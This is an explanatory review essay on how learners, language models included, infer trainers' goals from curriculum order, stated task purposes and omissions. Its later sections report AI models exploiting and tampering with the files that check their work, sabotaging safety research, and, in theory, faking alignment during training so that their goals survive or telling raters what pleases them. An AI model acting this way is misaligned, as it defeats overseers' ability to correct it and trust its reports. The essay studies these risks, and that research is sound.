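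Classifiers tend to represent simple features more strongly than difficult ones, and only partly because they learn the simple ones first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes an experiment in which networks fully learned a difficult feature before training on an easy one. This narrowed the gap between the two features, but the easy one still dominated the networks' internal representations.

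When the easy feature is a proxy, examples where it disagrees with the intended feature can correct the classifier's answers without removing the proxy from the network. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on labels that depended on a complex feature, while a simpler one usually agreed with it. Even when the two disagreed in only 1 percent of examples, the networks learned the complex feature perfectly, given unlimited data and enough time. If the two always agree, no example can correct the network's reliance on the proxy. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the easy feature then inevitably dominates in one simple type of network.

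Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons handled the two features, and that the group for the simple feature remained after the network had learned the complex one. Retraining only the last layer on examples in which the two features agreed no more often than they would by chance made the network rely less on the neurons for the simple feature.

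## Do language models pick up the order and purpose of their training?

Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Researchers often call the last part of this stage midtraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as programming problems, and an automatic check or another model scores the results. Developers usually fine-tune a model before using reinforcement learning, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A language model's curriculum is this sequence of stages and the documents, examples and tasks that developers choose for each.

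To infer a goal from this curriculum, a model would need some record of when it learned each task and some information about what each task was for.

### A trace of the training order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for a record of training order in a language model. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model couldn't use what it had learned about them in pretraining. They then split the people into six groups and fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on questions and answers about one group after another. Afterwards they asked about the strings in a form not used in fine-tuning and recorded the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

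In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the average activations for the six groups lay on a nearly straight line, in the order of training. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input. A probe could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for people left out of its training data. Neighbouring groups were harder to distinguish.

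The controls make a simple artifact unlikely. Probes did no better than chance when the six groups were mixed from the start, when the model had not been fine-tuned, or when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels. Balancing the groups for activation size and model confidence made little difference at most positions in the text. The effect also appeared in other models with up to 8 billion parameters.

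A group's position on the line seems to depend on how much the model trained on it as well as when. Training on an old group again moved it to the "recent" end, which suggests that the line reflects the latest exposure more than the first. But giving a group 15 passes instead of five also moved it towards that end. A learner that relied on this trace could confuse what came last with what it practised most. In the pigeon's training, those pointed to different goals. The trace also faded slowly. After 30 more passes over all the groups mixed together, a probe could still distinguish the first group from the last 63 percent of the time.

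To test whether a model could use the information, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned one in two stages and then trained it to say which stage a string came from. It was right for 79.8 percent of the strings held out of this training, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model needed special training to do this, and the researchers do not claim that models use the information in ordinary operation. A model that knew the order of its training would still have to work out the reason for it, just as a pigeon that remembered doing quarter turns before half turns would have to work out why its trainer had moved on.

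### Does changing the order change the result?

The order of training examples can affect a network even if the network keeps no usable record of it. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which networks learned arithmetic where numbers wrap round after 9,972, as hours do after 12. Every network saw the same examples equally often, and these covered only 0.3 percent of the possible problems. A network that saw the examples in a newly shuffled order on every pass got 0.30 percent of new problems right after 5,000 passes, while networks trained with either of two fixed orders reached 99.5 percent in fewer than 700. One of the fixed orders was random, so it helped even though nobody had designed it to.

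This was a narrow task, and the networks weren't language models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty and found much subtler effects. The models went through the same phases of learning in every order. The orders differed mainly in how stable training was, and this difference shrank as the models got larger.

Swapping whole stages can matter more, because in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own attempts, and earlier stages affect what it attempts. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that two versions of a model with equal accuracy responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning because they had reached that accuracy in different ways. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes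 swapping the last two stages. The gap between the resulting models was about three times the spread between repeated runs of one order. But the comparison used only one run in each order, so order may not have been the cause.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to teaching principles before behaviour. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the model to follow, and had another model add short first-person comments to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. The comments judged the documents' content by these values. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, while a second trained on the same comments only in midtraining. Both then had identical fine-tuning.

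The model that started early scored 14 percentage points higher on hard questions about the constitution. It also chose the risky option 19 points less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. But the model that started late was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. So the best time to start depended on whether the training was meant to teach values or a habit of refusing.

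Minder and colleagues also removed from the fine-tuning data every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article at about a fifth of its usual rate, while a model trained without the comments never cited it. So principles from the first stage had shaped behaviour that the later examples didn't demonstrate. However, the improvement on moral dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning examples resembled the comments.

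Other experiments give less reason to start early. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), text intended to make models better behaved worked almost as well when added only in the last 1 percent of pretraining as when used throughout. After fine-tuning, the models gave misaligned answers (ones that go against the developers' intentions, for example by deceiving the user) 15.2 percent of the time with the late text and 13.2 percent with text throughout. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced safety material at the start of pretraining, or after 20 or 60 percent of it. One of the later starts was often safest with ordinary text generation, but the earliest start was best when the model generated text with a method that steers away from harmful content. An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, so this experiment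 doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

### Telling the model what a task is for

A developer can also state the purpose of a task directly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on code that passed a programming problem's one visible test but didn't solve the problem. Such training ordinarily teaches a model to cheat in the same way. The researchers then repeated the training with the same code, but added an instruction to each problem asking for code that would pass only the given test. When tested without that instruction, the resulting model cheated less and solved more problems than the model trained without it.

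The method also worked in three other settings. In one, the researchers trained a model to predict the scores of restaurant reviews on data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores. A model trained this way normally relies on mentions of ambiance as a shortcut, but it did so much less when the training prompts said that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead worked much worse, as did irrelevant instructions in the other settings, such as "Answer in English." Tan and colleagues likewise found, in a companion paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), that only instructions with a relevant meaning worked.

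*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the mechanism as explaining away, and measures it by how much more likely an answer y to a question x becomes when the prompt includes the instruction s:

A = log π(y | x, with s) − log π(y | x, without s)

Here π is the probability that the model gives the answer before training. Suppose the model gives a cheating answer once in 1,000 times normally and half the time when the prompt instructs it to. To make that answer nearly certain, training without the instruction has to raise its log-probability by 6.9. Training with the instruction has to raise it by only 0.7, because the instruction already accounts for the other 6.2. Training with the instruction therefore puts less pressure on the model to cheat in general.

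This explanation also fits the finding that instructions that elicited the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually protected better against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. But wording could matter even when the meaning barely changed. In a test about agreeing with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. The training also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to misbehave on request.

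### How cheating on tasks spreads

Learning to cheat on tasks can lead a model to behave worse elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found it in models that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to exploit weaknesses in the checks on programming tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that these models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The rewards fitted more than one goal, since a model could have learned to pass the checks or, more broadly, to break rules whenever that was useful.

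*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model during training that exploits were acceptable, it still learned to use them, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The stated purpose of the tasks changed what the model learned from being rewarded for exploits. The effect may not be universal, since Jose and Stastny reproduced it but mention another team that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

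An earlier training stage can determine whether a model discovers exploits at all. In the task from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also earn the reward by tampering with the files that define or check the problem. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to tamper. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before giving them the same reinforcement learning. About 1.2 percent of these solutions (fewer than 200) involved tampering. Several models now learned to tamper, and one did so in 96 percent of its final attempts, though another of similar size still never did.

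The stronger model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, though nobody had asked it to. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the check, so the cheating examples were an artifact of how the curriculum was built. A pedagogical learner might have taken them as a sign that tampering was allowed.

But the result doesn't require that kind of inference, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model tries. Over 20,000 attempts, a model that tampers once in a million has about a 2 percent chance of ever being rewarded for it, while a model that tampers once in 1,000 will be rewarded about 20 times. Fine-tuning on a few cheating examples could easily raise the tampering rate that much. When the researchers removed those examples and repeated the training, the tampering rate stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 percent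 of the problems.

Models that had learned to tamper also cheated more on an unrelated set of programming problems. In one model, the share of apparently successful solutions that cheated rose from 3 percent before training to 38 percent after. The model cheated by a different method on these problems, so it had learned something more general than a single trick. Inoculation prompting suppressed tampering in Khalifa and colleagues' task, but the model solved fewer problems than it did after training on the cleaned-up data.

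### Teaching the purpose in advance

Jose and Stastny ran an experiment close to the one suggested in the first section, which changes only what the learner believes about its tasks. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented exploits as compatible with good conduct because exploits help developers find and fix weaknesses. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents, mixed with ordinary text, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming problems whose faulty tests rewarded exploits.

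Before the reinforcement learning, the documents seemed to have worked. The model spoke well of exploits, defended them in debates and approved of its own. But after it learned to exploit the tests, it became more misaligned than models that had never trained on the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in the four runs with the documents, and between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five without them. If the model had applied its belief that exploits were acceptable to its training, learning them should have done little harm to the rest of its behaviour. A prompt during training that called exploits acceptable kept the score close to that of models that had never learned to exploit anything.

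The documents may have failed because they had to overcome a link that pretraining had already established between cheating and bad character. Jose and Stastny tested this with 19,000 documents that introduced a new association, saying that models that exploit tests tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to exploit tests, it clearly gave more answers based on consequences when asked ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny also cite a study by Li and colleagues in which documents linked a preference for certain cheeses with pro-American values. Training a model to show one of these traits then led it to show the other.

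An earlier stage can therefore affect what a model concludes from later tasks, but not always in the intended direction. The experiment used one model, one set of tasks and about 200 million tokens of documents, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. A larger or more specific collection might have worked better. Research on teaching models the reasons for good behaviour is continuing, and *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) cites *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, as an example.

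### Inferring a purpose or responding to cues

The stated purpose of a task matters, perhaps because the model infers what its trainers want, or perhaps because it ties the behaviour to cues in the prompt. If it infers a purpose, an instruction and its opposite should have opposite effects. If it relies on cues, any prompt that shares enough wording or formatting with the training prompts could bring the behaviour back. The failure of irrelevant instructions doesn't show which explanation is right, because these instructions don't make the bad answers more likely and so can't explain them away in either case.

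Dubiński and colleagues found strong evidence for cues. They fine-tuned models on bad examples in ways that seemed to prevent wider misalignment, and then made the test prompts look more like the training prompts:

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | With prompts that resemble the training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
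| Insecure code, requested for teaching purposes (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% harmful fish recipes, 80% normal recipes without fish (GPT-4o) | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |

A trainer who wanted harmful fish recipes would presumably not also want bad advice about boredom on a fishing trip. The model seems to have connected fish with bad behaviour in general.

Prompts that said the opposite of the training instruction could also act as cues. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on examples that normally led a model to identify as Hitler when questions had a particular format, but added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. Telling them never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in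 a substantial share of answers. The results varied a lot between runs, and a different training instruction produced a much narrower trigger.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for training prompts that used an invented word to mark a kind of quarantine. Adding "quarantine" to a test prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on tests similar to the training. Prompts that negated the original instruction often still produced bad behaviour, so the model's response depended more on the invented word than on the meaning of the sentence.

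Cues matter less when a model trains on answers it wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. With the same prompt after training, the model gave misaligned replies on other topics 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the latter case, a prompt asking for right answers produced no misaligned replies. These results are closer to what we would expect if the model responded to the prompt's meaning, but a second model showed no comparable improvement.

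Including written reasoning in the training answers also seemed to help. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the original prompt fell from 18.4 percent to 3.1 percent. The reasoning explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which could have made the purpose clearer, but most of the improvement didn't depend on that explanation. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and left only the empty markers around it, the rate still fell to 6.3 percent.

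Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried describing the evaluator rather than the task. In one of their two small experiments, a model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and s points for wrongly accepting one, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. A label in the prompt indicated how easily the evaluator was swayed. If s is evenly distributed, it averages 1, so a model that ignores the label earns as much by agreeing with everything as by being honest. The rewards alone therefore can't separate honesty, the intended goal, from agreement, the proxy, but a model can use the label to predict when honesty earns more.

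After training, the researchers set the label to 0 percent, indicating a stricter evaluator than any the model had encountered. The model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with about 48 percent for models trained without labels or with shuffled ones. Six of the nine runs learned to use the label, while the other three stayed about as agreeable as before. The successful runs may have understood what a strict evaluator would want, or they may only have learned to agree less when the number was lower and extended that pattern to 0.

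The other experiment is harder to explain as a continued numerical pattern. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then used the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. The model was even-handed on 64.8 percent of test pairs, compared with 49.4 percent after training with shuffled labels. It may have used its knowledge of what "unbiased" means, whereas shuffled labels would have taught it to ignore labels. But the original model scored 82 percent when given the same instruction. The correct labels therefore prevented some of the damage from the slanted articles but did not make the model more even-handed than it was before fine-tuning.

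## Should a learner assume the curriculum was chosen to teach it?

A learner that treats its curriculum as a message can get more out of the same tasks, but it may also find a message where the trainer didn't leave one. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

1. The trainer chose the tasks with the intended goal in mind.
2. The learner is right about how trainers choose tasks.
3. The learner adopts the goal it infers.

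A learner that assumes its curriculum was chosen to teach it will infer a message the trainer never intended if the trainer chose the curriculum for another reason. It will also misread an intended message if it has the wrong idea of trainers. Even if it knows exactly what its trainer wants, it may do something else if it doesn't adopt the goal.

### Trainers with something else in mind

People let the goal influence which tasks they set. When people designed a curriculum for the virtual dog, they favoured commands that mentioned part of the final task. But programs that pick tasks by regret or progress respond mainly to the learner's weaknesses.

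The premise is also doubtful when an AI system trains on many kinds of tasks. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on software development, novel-writing, games, forecasting and much else. The company wants an automated scientist, and it picks many of the tasks because they make Alex more capable. Alex could reasonably infer that its trainers want it to be good at many things, but it couldn't tell from the games what those abilities are for.

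A learner can sometimes tell that its trainer is choosing tasks by difficulty, because they disappear soon after it masters them.

### Mistaking a person for a teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who isn't trying to teach, or to make the opposite mistake. In their example, a robot must learn from one demonstration whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, an ordinary walker uses the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both use the pavement.

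Suppose a robot thinks both rules are equally likely and sees somebody on the pavement. A literal robot assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3 to the grass being off limits. A pedagogical robot is certain that the grass is off limits, because it assumes a teacher would have used the grass if that were allowed.

The general result covers any situation in which the person and the robot share a payoff, U. It involves two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

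- H<sub>0</sub> pursues the goal without trying to teach.
- R<sub>0</sub>, the literal robot, is the best possible partner for H<sub>0</sub>.
- H<sub>1</sub>, the teacher, takes R<sub>0</sub> into account and does at least as well with it as H<sub>0</sub> does.
- R<sub>1</sub>, the pedagogical robot, is the best possible partner for H<sub>1</sub>.

Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>) ≥ U(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>) ≥ U(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>) ≥ U(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>)

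The proof takes three lines, one for each inequality:

1. R<sub>1</sub> is the best partner for H<sub>1</sub>, so R<sub>0</sub> can't do better with H<sub>1</sub>.
2. H<sub>1</sub> does at least as well with R<sub>0</sub> as H<sub>0</sub> does.
3. R<sub>0</sub> is the best partner for H<sub>0</sub>, so R<sub>1</sub> can't do better with H<sub>0</sub>.

To put numbers on this, suppose the robot now has an errand of its own. Crossing the grass gains 3 points if it's allowed and loses 3 if it isn't, and the pavement is worth nothing. The robot can also ask first, which costs half a point. After seeing somebody on the pavement, the literal robot still gives the grass a one in three chance of being allowed, so asking is worth 1/3 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, and it asks. The pedagogical robot sees no need to. If the grass is off limits half the time, the average results are:

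| Person | Robot | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | Pedagogical | 1.5 |
| Teacher | Literal | 1.25 |
| Ordinary walker | Literal | 1.125 |
| Ordinary walker | Pedagogical | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption may be safer. It is safer in the worst case, since the literal robot never averages less than 1.125 points and the pedagogical one can average 0.75. But the theorem doesn't determine which robot does better overall, because the two mistakes involve different people, and a designer can choose the robot but not the people. Here the pedagogical robot scores 0.25 points more than the literal one with a teacher and 0.375 less with anyone else, so it does better on average if more than 60 percent of people are teaching.

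### When real people try to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested the two robots on demonstrations that 60 people gave in an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each person moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour could be safe or take away 2 points per tile, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own score. Others also earned money for what a learner scored after watching them, which gave them a reason to teach. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes moved in loops to show that a colour was safe.

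As the theorem predicts, the pedagogical robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogical robot with people who were teaching, even though the pedagogical robot was designed for them. This difference wasn't statistically significant.

The pedagogical robot failed to beat the literal robot with real people even though its model of them came from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these demonstrations. It clearly did better when simulated people followed the model exactly. Real teachers varied more, and the teaching model described only 70 percent of them better than the ordinary model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogical robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 percent, while the literal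 robot's hardly changed. But 90 percent would still have beaten the literal robot, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody identified.

An obvious remedy is a better model of people. A blend of the two models predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either one alone, yet giving it to the pedagogical robot didn't improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example that amounts to the following. Trainers have one of two goals and set one of three tasks:

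| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What trainers with goal 1 set | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| What trainers with goal 2 set | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One learner correctly believes that trainers with goal 2 set task B a third of the time and task C two-thirds of the time. Another learner swaps these two frequencies. Both are right about trainers with goal 1. The accurate learner's model gives the nine observed choices four times the probability that the mistaken learner's model does. But the mistaken learner infers the goals better. Only task B leaves any doubt about the goal. When it is set, the accurate learner thinks the two goals equally likely, while the mistaken learner favours goal 2 by 2 to 1, and two of the three B tasks did come from trainers with goal 2.

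The mistake helps only because it cancels another one. Both learners assume that the two goals are equally common, although six of the nine tasks came from trainers with goal 2. When a learner is wrong in several ways, correcting one mistake can make its conclusions worse.

Learners can also be wrong about which options the trainer had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot watches somebody buy an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts. It wrongly assumes that the shopper also saw a cheaper pack with more peanuts and dull packaging, so it might conclude that the shopper cares about packaging. At worst, such errors push the robot's beliefs towards the opposite of the truth, though others do much less harm. The rock samples that all came from one quarry would likewise mislead a learner that thought the geologist could have picked from anywhere.

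### The case for expecting a teacher

Those who favour pedagogical learners point out that people who want a robot's help have a reason to make themselves understood. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, model a cook and a kitchen robot working towards the same meal, though only the cook knows which meal it is. The cook has a reason to teach only because a robot that knows the recipe is more useful.

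Suppose the cook wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot believes the cook wants salad. The cook waits instead of adding spinach. The pedagogical robot reasons that a cook who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switches to soup. The literal robot assumes the cook acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out what the cook wants.

With four possible recipes, the two approaches produced the right meal this often:

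| How reliably the cook picks the best action | Literal approach | Pedagogical approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Medium (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| High (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

These cooks were simulations that behaved exactly as the pedagogical robot assumed, so the second premise was true by design. The comparison changed both the cook and the robot, because the cook in the literal approach ignored what the robot might infer. In Milli and Dragan's notation, the table compares U(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>) with U(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>). The soup example better isolates the robot's contribution, because the cook acted the same way under both approaches.

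Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the cook and the robot could settle on different conventions, as in the example of the café that opens for two seasons. They suggest that people usually converge on the most obvious convention, and that robots will need to do the same. The calculations are also demanding, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation needed by using the fact that the human already knows the goal.

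Better support comes from the virtual dog and the teacher-aware learner. Given tasks or examples that real people had chosen, both did better when they assumed that the choice was informative.

A learner can also allow for doubt about whether it is being taught. If the robot on the pavement thought there was a 50 percent chance that the walker was teaching, it would put the chance that the grass was allowed at 20 percent, and asking would still be worthwhile. It would stop asking only when the chance that the walker was teaching passed 60 percent. This hedging suits a learner that is unsure about its trainer, although a similar blend that Milli and Dragan tried didn't help their robot.

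### What a missing task means

Suppose none of a robot's training tasks involves lava. The robot could conclude that lava doesn't matter, because a trainer who cared about it would have included it. The preschoolers who stopped exploring the toy after a complete lesson seem to have reasoned this way. Alternatively, the trainer may never have thought of lava, in which case the robot doesn't know whether lava matters.

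How far the robot should go towards the first reading depends on how thorough it thinks the trainer was. Say it starts with a 50 percent belief that its trainer minds lava, and that a trainer who minded and had thought of it would always have included it:

| Chance that the trainer thought of lava | Belief that lava matters, after a curriculum without any |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
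| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The robot's choice should also depend on how much it could lose. If driving into unwanted lava loses 100 points and going round loses 4, the robot should go round even if the chance that the lava is unwanted is only 9 percent, because the expected loss from crossing is 9 points. At 1 percent, the expected loss is 1 point, so the robot should cross.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built the cautious reading into an algorithm. An engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt, prefers the robot to stay on the dirt, and forgets that there might be lava. Her reward function therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that took it literally might drive straight through. Inverse reward design treats the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants, and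 interprets it in the light of the surroundings she wrote it for:

1. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's reward function. It adds up the features of that behaviour, such as steps, grass tiles and lava tiles, and calls the totals φ.
2. For each set of weights w that Alice might really have in mind, it calculates how good that behaviour would be, which is w · φ.
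3. It assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if the resulting behaviour is good by her real standards.
4. It combines this likelihood with its prior belief about w.
5. In a new environment, it draws a sample of weights from its updated belief and plans a route that does well under the worst of them.

The likelihood in the third step is

P(reward function | w) = e<sup>β w · φ</sup> / Z(w)

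β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Z(w) is the sum of e<sup>β w · φ</sup> over all the reward functions she might have written, each with its own φ. Without this division, the robot would favour weights that made every kind of behaviour look good.

For example, suppose the training environment offers only two routes, one across a single grass tile and one that takes two extra steps. Alice can write a reward function that leads to either route, and she writes the one for the detour. With β = 1, she would do so 95 percent of the time if she minded a grass tile as much as five steps, and 12 percent of the time if she didn't mind grass at all. Her choice therefore favours the five-step penalty over no penalty by 8 to 1. But neither route contains lava, so her choice would be equally likely whether lava was terrible, harmless or wonderful. The robot's belief about lava doesn't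 change, and the robot plans with that belief, which may be very uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulated grids. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. When the robot could recognize lava as a separate kind of terrain, inverse reward design reliably kept it out of the lava. In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training. During testing, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the robot went to a target that both sensors recognized. An agent that reasoned this way in CoinRun would treat both the coin and the right-hand end of the level as possible goals, because its training hadn't separated them.

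The more realistic versions gave the robot only 50 numbers for each tile and no label for lava. The robot still did much better than one that took its reward function literally when the reward depended directly on those numbers. Both robots had more trouble when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every tile as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The researchers generated all the reward functions, so the results don't show how well the method handles the mistakes real engineers make.

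This learner assumes less than a pedagogical learner does. It assumes that Alice wrote a reward function that works on her training tasks, but not that she chose those tasks to be informative. As a result, it learns nothing from what she left out, even when she left it out on purpose.

A robot that plans for the worst can also be too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. If nine out of ten unfamiliar things would each gain it 2 points and the tenth would lose it 10, avoiding all ten would prevent a loss of 10 points but give up a gain of 18. The robot would do less and less as its surroundings became less like its training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the solution will be for the robot to ask its designer about whatever remains uncertain.

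### Knowing the goal without adopting it

Even a learner that has inferred the goal correctly may not pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes between internalizing the training objective, so that the system pursues it, and modeling the objective, so that the system knows it in the same way it knows any other fact.

They illustrate the difference with an agent in a small grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B. There are five runs, and only the first two are training. If the agent goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice, training leaves its goal alone and it can reach B three times. An agent that knew all this would therefore behave perfectly during training. Hubinger and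 colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and propose that it requires three things:

- The system cares about what happens after training has changed it.
- It knows that training is selecting it for some objective, and has an idea of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end.

They suggest that a system could learn the objective by reasoning about why it receives the tasks it does, though this might take a much more advanced system than the other ways of learning it. A pedagogical learner reasons this way. The same inference would help a system whose goal was to serve its trainer and one whose goal was only to appear to do so.

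The third premise describes a system whose goal is to do whatever it believes the objective to be. For such a system, a better understanding of the objective leads directly to better behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues consider such a system possible but doubt that training will favour it. A system needs an idea of the objective before its goal can refer to it. If it already has other long-term goals by then, it has a reason to pretend to share the objective, and pretending earns the same reward. They describe this analysis as speculative.

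Cotra describes a related danger in which understanding the trainers makes matters worse. Alex, the model in Cotra's scenario, knows a great deal about its training and about the psychology of the people who rate its work. When those people are wrong about something, Alex earns more reward by telling them what they believe than by telling the truth. Over many such cases, training favours what Cotra calls "playing the training game", which means looking good to the raters and knowingly disregarding their intentions whenever that earns more reward. Honesty could at best earn as much reward, and only if no training task ever rewarded deceit. The scenario deliberately assumes that the company training Alex takes only basic precautions.

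Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is &lt;1% Likely by Default*, replies that the order in which a model learns things matters. A language model learns from ordinary text what it means to follow directions and respect ethical norms, before it has any significant goals. Later training then only has to point the model at an idea it already has, so there would be no reason for a separate proxy goal to form. If the model's idea of the goal is slightly wrong, it can't pretend, because it doesn't know that its own goal differs from the intended one. Tasks that expose the difference would correct both its behaviour and its idea. Wheaton also argues that training is unlikely to accidentally produce goals that extend beyond the current episode, since each update improves only measured performance.

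This reply works only if training includes tasks that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Wheaton says the theory of deceptive alignment also assumes such tasks, because an agent whose proxy fitted every task would have nothing to hide. The argument explicitly excludes systems that pursue reward directly, so it doesn't answer Cotra's main worry.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* takes an intermediate position. If rewards are flawed, some other goal earns more than the intended one, which makes the intended goal less likely to be learned. But developers don't train models until they reach the highest possible reward, and current models often stay close to what they learned from text. A model could therefore learn an intended goal that developers have made very prominent, even if another goal would earn more reward.

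The same essay mentions a test that could help tell motives apart, in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that pursues reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants to keep its influence after training will refuse, so refusing doesn't prove that the model shares its developers' goal.

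### How trainers can leave less to guesswork

Distinguishing tasks have the strongest evidence behind them, since they can correct a learner that never thinks about its trainer. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of levels made a large difference, and minimax-regret training can often find such levels automatically. But Hubinger and colleagues note that ruling out every simpler alternative gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complex. A goal that takes 20 bits to describe has about a million simpler rivals, and one that takes 40 bits has about a trillion. A well-chosen task can eliminate a large share of these rivals, but a person or an algorithm has to find it first.

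Removing the trainer's favourite option can help reveal her other preferences. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), Alice is training an assistant to book flights. She adjusts its reward function until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, then stops. She has forgotten to specify that she dislikes overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly picked one. Under their method, she chooses between two reward functions that would each book a flight other than her favourite: a $6 overnight flight or an $8 daytime one. Her choice reveals a preference about overnight flights that the original task could not.

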